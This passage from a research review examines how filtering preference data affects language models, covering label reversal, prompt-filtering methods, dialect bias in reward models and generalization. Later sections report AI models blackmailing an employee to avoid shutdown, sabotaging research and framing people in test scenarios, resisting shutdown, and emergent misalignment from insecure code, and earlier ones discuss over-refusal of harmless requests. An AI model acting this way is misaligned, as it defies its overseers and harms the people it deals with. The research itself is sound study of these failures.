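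Because Selective DPO's selection depends on the label, it could exaggerate reward gaps in the same way as a unanimity rule. Gao and colleagues found larger gaps between chosen and rejected responses after Selective DPO. They count this in the method's favor, along with better accuracy, but one would also expect larger gaps after removing labels that contradict a model's predictions.

AlpacaEval 2 doesn't show how the models handled the kinds of input that the method dropped, because it combines all 805 prompts into one win rate. Some of those prompts may be difficult, since nobody filtered them out. GSM8K is a closer test, because many of the difficult pairs involved math. The Mistral model's score on it fell from 30.4 to 14.5, and all four models tested did worse than with ordinary DPO, though two of them by less than 3 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the Mistral result partly to the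 exclusion and partly to formatting, since the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test marked as wrong.

Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the Mistral model's math score back up to 28.6. Its average across six tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.1, compared with 60.5 for ordinary DPO. This favors moderate exclusion, but it also shows that a model's abilities can depend heavily on the cutoff, which a developer might choose using AlpacaEval alone.

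### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some judgments express no real preference. To test this, they looked for people who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by their users. One person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, a difference that is hard to explain by values or taste.

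Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what came to mind. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers would exclude ratings that reflect no real preference or give them less weight. They would keep ratings based on opinions formed on the spot but interpret them cautiously, because they still carry some information about what people care about.

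This complicates the findings of *Diverging Preferences*. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, without asking the annotators to judge them again. If two annotators choose at random between a long answer and a short one and choose differently, a reader could easily conclude that they disagree about length. Some of the apparent differences in taste may therefore be noise. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most preference datasets lack the repeated judgments needed to tell how many are.

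Removing inconsistent annotators can also shift the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half. This helps explain why so many majority verdicts changed when the researchers removed the least consistent people. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make content seem less harmful than it is. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent without considering each prompt carefully, so a consistency filter may also favor people who use the top of the scale.

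The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so they had no test set on which to compare models. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Reversing discarded labels

Reward models often contradict the labels in their own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model trained partly on an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave a higher score to the response the human annotator rejected. No pairs had been dropped from this data, so the check included disputed ones.

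Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which responses were more helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. The researchers attribute part of the disagreement to noisy or ambiguous entries. When both models disagree with a label, the label may be wrong, but the models may also share a bias.

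*Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million public comparisons and discarded about 14 million, mostly because automatic judges contradicted the recorded preference. It then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data. The average score of its 8-billion-parameter reward model across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and the model improved on every benchmark.

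People who checked a random sample agreed with 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of the labels that the developers had kept. Much of the discarded data therefore seems to have contained useful comparisons that were labeled wrongly. This is evidence for checking comparisons carefully as well as against deleting them. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the initial dataset in an earlier version of the project barely improved results.

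Gao and colleagues got no such benefit from reversing labels, probably because they chose pairs differently. They reversed the labels on all the pairs with the highest loss, including correct labels on hard problems. The Skywork developers chose pairs using a reward model trained on human-verified judgments, which identifies mistakes better than high loss does. But because that model also determines the reversed labels, the new model may be learning to copy it, including its errors.

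The Skywork developers call the result purely empirical and did not have the budget to verify the reversed pairs thoroughly. They warn that some of these pairs may contain noisy judgments, or preferences that few people share, and that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless. If the 92% figure held for all 14 million pairs, more than a million reversed labels would still be wrong or open to dispute.

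The benchmarks also probably contain few of the ambiguous pairs that the project excluded. Annotators discarded a pair if they could not tell which response was better, for instance when a user asked something vague and both responses requested clarification in different words. Reversing the label on such a pair wouldn't help, because neither order is right. The developers looked through several of the test sets and found that the preferences in them were strong. The higher average is therefore good evidence about comparisons with a clear winner, but weak evidence about close calls or vague prompts like "Should I tell her?"

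Early experiments suggest one reason to keep opposing preferences out of the data. Reward models trained on a mixture of them tended to pick up superficial patterns, such as the format of the text, though this is only a preliminary observation. Adding a description of what each user wanted seemed to reduce the problem, which would let a developer keep both preferences.

### Learning to ask a clarifying question

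Even if ambiguous prompts stay in the data, annotators may teach the wrong response to them. Suppose three people send "Should I tell her?" One has planned a surprise party, another has seen a friend's husband with someone else, and the third has received a worrying diagnosis. An answer about the party helps only one of them. A clarifying question could lead to a good answer for all three, but an annotator who sees only the first reply has to compare a complete answer with a question that hasn't helped yet.

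Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants so often guess what a user means. They proposed judging a clarifying question by the answer it eventually leads to. For each prompt, they simulated $k$ users who each had a different answer $y_i$ in mind. Each user replied to the question, the model gave a final answer $\hat{y}_i$, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted:

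$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

A direct answer is scored in the same way, except that every user gets the same answer. If a question and a direct answer satisfy the same number of users, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages unnecessary questions. In the example, a direct answer scores at most one third, while a good question can score 1.

Compared with standard preference labels, this method improved F1 by 4 to 5% across three base models. F1 here measures how well a model recovers the answers that different users wanted, with a penalty for wrong ones. The method also made models 3% more accurate at deciding whether a clarifying question was necessary. The test set contained 1,172 ambiguous questions and 788 clear ones, so it covered the kind of prompt that annotation often excludes. However, these were short factual questions, and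 GPT-4 simulated the users. Someone asking for personal advice may not have a fixed answer in mind, or may find a clarifying question annoying.

This experiment changed how ambiguous prompts were judged but kept them in the training data for both methods, so it doesn't show how much worse a model does without them. None of the studies described here tested that directly, which would mean training two otherwise identical models, one with ambiguous prompts and one without, and comparing them on new ambiguous prompts.

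Common tests can also penalize a model for asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to underspecified prompts out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also used their distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In six cases, one model asked for clarification while others answered directly, and the model that asked lost in five of the six.

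Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks that use AI judges. That would stop the judges from penalizing a reasonable policy, such as asking for clarification when a request is unclear. But a developer who follows this advice needs a separate test for unclear requests, in which a clarifying question can count as a good response.

More recent work teaches the same skill through reinforcement learning. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for both the timing and the usefulness of its questions, and reports more completed tasks and shorter conversations in ambiguous situations. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for questions that yield useful information with a bonus that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The model asked useful questions but too rarely when trained with only the first reward, and asked more often but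 learned less from the replies when trained with only the bonus.

That bonus requires a label on each training example saying whether the request is ambiguous, so a developer who has deleted the ambiguous requests cannot use it. The labels also reflect what the annotators themselves find unclear, and the paper warns that a model trained on them may work less well for people who phrase things differently. An annotator might mark a clipped or ungrammatical message as ambiguous even though the sender's friends would understand it at once. The assistant would then learn to ask such senders what they meant when their messages were already clear.

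## Experiments that leave out offensive or badly written inputs

As with ambiguous prompts, no experiment has trained models with and without real offensive or badly written prompts and then tested them on such prompts. Some experiments filter the training prompts but test only on polished requests. Others test on toxic or garbled text but change a different part of the training or train nothing.

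### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, the text a model learns from before annotators compare responses. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether this makes the finished model less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they treat as almost entirely toxic, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity and had each version continue 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. An automated service rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

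| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean text only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean text only | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

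Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as it generates text. Without any treatment, the version whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the version trained only on clean text. After each treatment in the table, it was less toxic than the clean version. The DPO result matters most because both versions trained on the same general preference data. DPO lowered the clean version's ToxiGen score by about 2.5 points and the other version's by 22, and afterward the two predicted ordinary web text almost equally well.

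Li and colleagues explain this by proposing that if toxic text is rare in pretraining, the model's internal pattern for toxicity overlaps with its patterns for unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. They found that simple classifiers could recognize toxic text from the model's internal activity slightly better when pretraining had included 4chan. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the pretraining data and rose at higher proportions.

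These results concern the pretraining of a small model, so they don't show what happens when a developer leaves offensive prompts out of preference data. The versions with 4chan data also trained on more text in total, because the clean part stayed the same size. Unlike in most of the tests in this section, the prompts did include offensive material, and many were chosen because they tend to provoke toxic output. But the ratings covered only toxicity, so a polite reply that ignored the tenant's noise complaint would score as well as one that explained how to report it.

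In the experiment, the same preference data helped much less when the model had seen little toxic text in pretraining. A developer who filters such text from both pretraining and annotation may therefore lose more than one who removes it only from annotation, to spare annotators.

### Dropping prompts that get poor responses

The largest reported gains from excluding prompts come from Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a method from Meta. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a poor prompt can be recognized by its responses. If a request is unclear, the responses will vary widely in quality and some will be bad.

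The RIP experiments started with 20,000 English prompts from WildChat, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 responses to each. A reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected pair. RIP kept a prompt only if the rejected response was above the median in both score and length, and the score gap between the two responses was below the median. This left 4,538 prompts. The researchers then trained the same Llama model with DPO on the filtered and unfiltered sets, and repeated the comparison on HelpSteer2 with its human ratings.

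| Training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, unfiltered, with a less extreme rejected response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| WildChat, prompts that an AI judge called useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| WildChat, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
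| HelpSteer2, RIP | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

RIP also raised the Arena-Hard score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 70.5 to 82.9. The gains were therefore not confined to small models, although the experiments with Selective DPO might have suggested they would be. However, the same thresholds kept 44% of the prompts for the larger model, compared with 23% for the smaller one.

It is less clear that RIP's gains came from removing badly written prompts. When an AI judge filtered the prompts without seeing any responses, two scores rose and the AlpacaEval score fell. Choosing a less extreme rejected response, without dropping any prompts, produced about half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and nearly three quarters of its gain on WildBench. On HelpSteer2, the best version of RIP used only the length of the rejected response. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on better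 pairs of responses.

The makeup of the filtered data supports this. Yu and colleagues had two AI models grade a large sample of the prompts, and the share that both graded as low quality fell from 22.9% before filtering to 8.9% afterward. If those shares hold for the whole set, RIP removed about nine in ten of the low-quality prompts but also nearly three quarters of the others. The low-quality prompts included fragments of film scripts, stories and code with no clear request. These are much less useful to an assistant than the misspelled question about the pill, which has a clear answer.

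RIP's rules can also remove good prompts. The ideal reply to "Should I tell her?" is a short question, but RIP drops the prompt if the lowest-scoring of its 64 responses is that short. Yu and colleagues also note that many prompts with large score gaps were technical questions that lacked detail and were not necessarily of low quality.

If the filter made the model worse at handling such inputs, none of the three tests would reveal much of the harm. Arena-Hard consists of 500 challenging requests, and WildBench uses 1,024 difficult ones selected from WildChat. On WildBench's coding tasks, the score rose from 37.1 to 41.4 although the filter had removed many vague technical questions. This is good evidence that the model got better at well-specified coding requests, but little evidence of how it handles vague ones. More recent tests also screen their prompts. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward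 models, began with 5,551 prompts and removed 1,276 because they were not in English or told the model to adopt a persona.

A single cutoff can also change the mix of subjects, because some subjects tend to get lower scores than others. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), which presents a method for generating training prompts, reports this effect from applying RIP's cutoff to all its prompts. The method instead generates several prompts from each set of examples and keeps the one with the highest score, which compares each prompt only with similar ones.

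Poor responses can harm training even when the prompt is fine. DPO makes the chosen response more likely, so a bad chosen response takes probability away from better ones. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore dropped a pair whenever the model being trained could write a response that scored higher than the chosen one. This improved small models trained on mixed-quality data. But dropping the pair also removes the prompt, which a developer could keep by writing a better response to it.

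### Refusals of harmless requests

An assistant could learn to refuse harmless requests that look harmful (over-refusal) if its preference data contained few examples in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. RIP shows how a filter might remove such examples by accident.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and a large Llama model respond to each WildChat prompt three times, and counted the prompt as unsafe if any response declined for safety reasons. By this measure, 12.27% of the prompts were unsafe before filtering and none were afterward. Since one cautious response was enough, the unsafe category probably included many harmless requests, and the tenant's message, with its slur, could easily have been among them.

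RIP removed these prompts because refusals tend to be short and get low scores. Suppose someone asks where to have a sick dog put down. The highest-scoring of the 64 responses is sympathetic and suggests calling a vet, and the lowest-scoring is a one-line refusal. Training on that pair would teach the model to help, but RIP drops it because the refusal is too short. For a dangerous request, dropping the pair could make the model safer if the reward model had scored a detailed answer above a refusal, and less safe if the reverse. Yu and colleagues suggest that the filter might improve safety, but they did not evaluate safety.

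Reward models sometimes favor unhelpful refusals. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices on mainstream English texts and on versions automatically converted to African American English. One model favored a sympathetic answer about a sick dog in mainstream English but a refusal in the converted version. Another favored a refusal over an explanation for the prompt "What identity theft?", converted from "What is identity theft?" The opposite error also occurred when a prompt requested the PIN of a partner's iPhone. One model favored the refusal in mainstream English but the reply "1234" in the converted version.

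These failures are individual examples that the researchers selected, so they don't show how often over-refusal happens or whether an exclusion caused it. To find out, a developer could train on WildChat with and without the prompts that some model had refused, then count how often each resulting model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers dangerous ones. Tests such as XSTest already include both harmless requests that sound dangerous and truly dangerous ones. Both are necessary because a model that answered everything would have no over-refusals.

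### Training on instructions with errors

Bad writing is easier to study than offensive content, because researchers can add errors to a clean prompt without changing the right answer. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of exclusion. The researchers trained four models on the same 122,806 examples and varied only the share of instructions that contained errors, from none to all. The errors were misspelled, shuffled, deleted, replaced or inserted words, and missing function words such as "the" and "of". Most of the methods altered about a quarter of the words in an instruction, compared with the three of nine words that are misspelled in the question about the pill.

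The researchers then added the same kinds of error to existing tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when every test instruction contained errors. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning.

| Model | MMLU, trained on clean instructions | MMLU, trained on noisy instructions | BIG-Bench Hard, trained on clean instructions | BIG-Bench Hard, trained on noisy instructions |
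|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

In six of these eight comparisons, training on noisy instructions made a difference of less than one point. The largest effect was in the smaller Qwen model. Before this training, it scored 54.9 on the noisy version of BIG-Bench Hard. Training on clean instructions lowered its score to 50.6, while training on an even mix of clean and noisy ones left it at 54.8. Clean training barely changed its score on the clean version of the test, from 66.7 to 66.8, so a developer who tested only on clean instructions would have missed the loss.

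That is the clearest sign in these experiments that training only on well-written inputs can make a model worse at badly written ones, but it happened in only one of the four models. The other three did better on the noisy test after training on well-written inputs than before.

The results on the team's third test, the GSM8K math problems, are hard to interpret. The smaller Qwen model's score fell from about 80 to 13 when a quarter of the instructions were noisy, then rose to about 45 when all of them were. A model should not improve as the errors increase, so the scoring of the mixed tests may be faulty.

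Alajrami and colleagues altered only the instruction and left the accompanying text intact. The tests also began with several worked examples, from which a model could often infer the task. In another experiment, a model trained on instructions with all their words shuffled did slightly better on clean tests than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the instructions mattered little. In a message like the one about the pill, however, the errors are in the question itself, and the model has no other text to work from.

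Missing words can affect a model's answers more than misspellings. The larger Llama model answered correctly when asked "Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order", where the meaning was still recoverable, but chose the wrong answer to a similar question that had become ambiguous because the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. This fits the earlier argument that excluding ambiguous prompts should do more damage than excluding misspelled ones.

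Each training example also paired an instruction with a single response rather than comparing several responses. The clean condition is closer to rewriting prompts in good English, as the Jais 2 developers did, than to deleting them.

### African American English

A filter for spelling or writing quality may also treat dialect as error. African American English, for example, has its own consistent grammar, which allows sentences such as "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Filters for offensive language may remove text in this dialect too, since Mire and colleagues cite research showing that tweets written in it are more likely to be labeled offensive.

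Models seem to have more trouble with African American English than with random errors. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models reasoning problems in standard American English and in several altered forms. African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while translating the problems into other languages or randomly changing characters lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, first in their original form and then with the prompts and both responses converted to African American English by a set of rules. All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Because the original comparisons came from RewardBench's filtered set, the experiment tested how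 the models handle the dialect in well-formed requests, not in everyday messages.

Exclusion is a plausible cause, because African American English is rare in preference data. Mire and colleagues used a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the dialect. Texts that people had written in it averaged 0.39, while the training data for 13 of the reward models averaged between 0.05 and 0.08. But these averages varied too little for a comparison of the models to show whether more of the dialect would help.

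The conversion may also account for some of the drop. In one response, the rules turned "ways to manage" into "wase to manned" and "person" into "pussen". Speakers of the dialect who checked an earlier set of converted texts thought the meaning was mostly intact, but gave the texts only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model might misjudge such text for the same reasons it misjudges typing errors.

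Mire and colleagues had the 17 reward models score pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in mainstream English and one in African American English. When the African American English version had been converted automatically, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. When a person had written it, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, so these scores don't measure how accurately the models choose between responses, but they suggest that the converted texts exaggerate the models' bias against the dialect.

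The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used standard English.

### Causes that come before annotation

Some of the dialect gap exists before anyone collects preference data, so leaving the dialect out of that data can't have caused all of it. Yang measured how well nine base models, which had only been pretrained, predicted the same problems in African American English and in standard English. On average, the models assigned each token of the African American English version a little over half the probability they assigned to a token of the standard version.

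Yang also tested ten reward models by giving them the same problem in standard English and in the dialect, with the same correct answer. Most showed a small preference for one form, which varied by task. On average, they favored standard English for problems about algorithms and the dialect for problems about logic and planning. In one family of reward models, starting from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model reversed the preference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* similarly reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed consistently in the values they favored.

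Prejudice against the dialect's speakers may also originate early in training. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from developers in several parts of the world. Nine of them associated African American English with more negative adjectives in a scenario about a neighbor, and all ten did so in one about a roommate. The study attributes this to the web text that all such models train on, but it can't rule out another explanation, that developers in different countries leave the same things out of their preference data.

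Even if a fault begins in pretraining, exclusion may help it persist. Preference data can correct what a model learned from the web, but not if the data leaves out the dialect. Yang trained no models and so could not separate the effects of pretraining and exclusion. A developer could do so by training two reward models from the same base model, adding comparisons written by speakers of the dialect to the data for only one of them. If that model had a smaller accuracy gap on new comparisons by other speakers of the dialect, the difference would show how much of the gap better preference data can remove.

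## How far trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar users and situations

Leaving a kind of input out of annotation does little harm if models learn to handle it well from the rest of the data. For example, a developer wouldn't need comparisons from speakers of African American English if models applied what they learned from other people's prompts equally well to prompts from these speakers. Researchers have tested how far trained behavior carries over between groups of users and between kinds of situation, with very different results.

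### Training on one group of users and testing on another

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real prompts to test how far trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar users and situations. Their framework, LENS, starts from 479,000 English prompts in WildChat, each paired with an OpenAI model's response. They sorted the prompts by date, by type of user (how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day) and by location, such as California, Paris or Tokyo. They trained three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 sets of prompts and responses, which made 81 models.

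Each test compared a model with one trained on prompts from the same population as the test prompts. For example, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and another trained on prompts from California both answered 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o judged which response to each prompt was better. There were 192 such pairings of training and test prompts. The table gives a similarity score called MAUVE, which is close to 1 when two sets of prompts are alike. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

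| Training and test prompts differ in | Pairings | Similarity | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Models trained on the wrong population lost 73% of comparisons on average. The largest model did no better than the smaller ones.

The 44% in the table is a loss rate against a rival model, not a fall in accuracy. If two models both answer 95 of 100 questions correctly, but one writes answers of a slightly more suitable length, a judge might prefer that model's answer 88 times. With as many ties as in the tests by date, two equally good models would each lose about 41% of the time, so 44% is a small deficit. The deficit tended to grow as the gap between the training and test dates widened.

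The tests by date were also easier than the others. The rival model trained on prompts from every period up to and including the test period, so much of its data came from the same months as the other model's. In the tests by user type and location, the two models trained on data from separate groups.

Those results are remarkably lopsided, given that all the models learned to imitate responses from OpenAI's models. Seegmiller and Preum tested each pair of groups in both directions, and models almost always won on their own group's prompts and lost on other groups'. Better data from one group can't by itself explain this pattern. If the California data had produced a better model overall, that model would also have won on Tokyo's prompts.

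Part of this advantage may come from training on the same individuals rather than the same group. People who sent many prompts often reused a template. One template, which appeared several times in the researchers' sample, was an instruction to write a very short reply to a message and return nothing else. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the training data, but they don't describe removing other prompts by the same people. A competing model trained on near copies of a template would have learned what the person who wrote it wanted. Repeating the test with people who contributed to neither training set would help, as would reporting how often a model loses to another trained on a different sample from the same group.

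The models also learned by imitating one response per prompt, not from preference comparisons, so the results don't show how a reward model would judge responses to an unfamiliar group. Each model learned to be an assistant from only 5,000 to 10,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial assistant gets. The researchers used a version of WildChat with toxic conversations already removed, so it probably would not have included the tenant's message with the slur. LENS is good evidence that training on a group's own prompts helps a small model serve that group, but weaker evidence about how badly a large assistant serves people whose prompts its developer left out.

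### From giving advice to acting alone

Anthropic has studied a failure that seems to have come from a gap in its training data. In its tests of "agentic misalignment", a model works inside a fictional company, with tools such as email, and has an opportunity to do something clearly unethical. In one scenario, the model can try to avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an employee's affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

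When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its alignment data consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this gap was largely responsible for the models' misbehaviour. They think that in a situation the alignment data didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AIs. This explanation fits the result of one test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

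To fill the gap, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They compared this with training on "difficult advice", conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asks the assistant what to do. Here the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant takes no action. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

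| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, without a final rewrite of the responses | 3 million | 19% |

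Training on the advice data matched the best result from training on test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on such audits, even when it nearly eliminated misbehavior on the original test, so a developer who looked only at that test would have thought the problem was solved.

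The advice conversations barely helped without a final rewrite, in which Claude compared each response with Anthropic's constitution for the model and revised it to fit. The constitution states how Claude should behave and why.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the test-like transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic had trained on preference data for RLHF. This worked even less well than asking a language model to pick out the good behavior. They believe the reward model had not learned what appropriate behavior looks like in these situations, which would mean it had the same gap as the assistant it was meant to correct.

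In one experiment, the researchers added more varied background instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat prompts for reinforcement learning, without changing the user's message. Behavior in the agentic tests then improved somewhat faster during training, perhaps because the model became less likely to treat the presence of tools as a sign that its usual standards did not apply.

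These results come from one company's tests of its own models. The researchers tried many datasets before settling on difficult advice, so some of that dataset's advantage on the original test may come from choosing the best of many attempts, though the separate audit makes it less likely that luck explains all of it. The audit looks for misconduct, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become better at answering vague or misspelled questions.

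Anthropic does not regard the general problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. That assessment came in December, seven months after the advice experiments. It is consistent with their results, since most of the datasets that Kutasov and colleagues compared worked less well than the best one. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, in an essay quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026).

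### Safety data about the wrong danger

A large safety dataset can still leave out a kind of danger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them 4,174 questions about loss of control, meaning situations in which an AI might deceive its developers, seek power or resist being shut down. Each question offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one.

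When synthetic documents about AIs that behave well made up about 1% of the training text, harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%. On another set of questions, for which the researchers generated no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most existing text about AI lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22%, so adding good examples seems to have helped the model more than removing bad ones.

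All the models then went through the same later training, which included about 150,000 safety examples and 26,000 safety preference pairs. These came largely from public datasets on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text. Even with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model without the added documents chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with them. In several settings, the behavior of the model with the added documents became slightly worse during the later training.

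Tice and colleagues attribute that decline to a mismatch between the two kinds of safety data. Learning to refuse a request for a bomb recipe may not teach a model to be honest with its developer. The explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the later training with safety data about loss of control, so they haven't shown that matching data would have prevented the decline.

The benefit of the documents may be narrow, because both sets of questions used the same two-option format. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to extend the result to a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, mainly on mathematics and code, and no safety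 training.

The benefit of training on good examples faded as the tests became less like the training documents. On the two-option questions, the version trained on good examples still did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic chats, those two versions scored about the same on all but two tests, and neither did worse than the version with no added documents. When the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

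Kutasov and colleagues had more success than OpenAI with training on documents. In one experiment, training on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their documents described the model's own intended character, and the later training aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI used stories about other AIs, followed by training on unrelated tasks. Either difference could explain the results, and no experiment has tested them separately.

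### Faults that return in particular contexts

Corrective data can also appear to work everywhere because the tests resemble it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies this using emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice.

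In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. Afterward, the model gave no harmful answers to general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were harmful when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

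The effect was larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats, in proportions up to 90% code. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time at every proportion. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

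Corrective training worked much better when it came after the bad data instead of being mixed with it. GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were harmful. That is about ten times the rate without the instruction, but far below the 25% for the model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code. The chat examples therefore seem to have corrected most of the fault, even in a format unlike their own.

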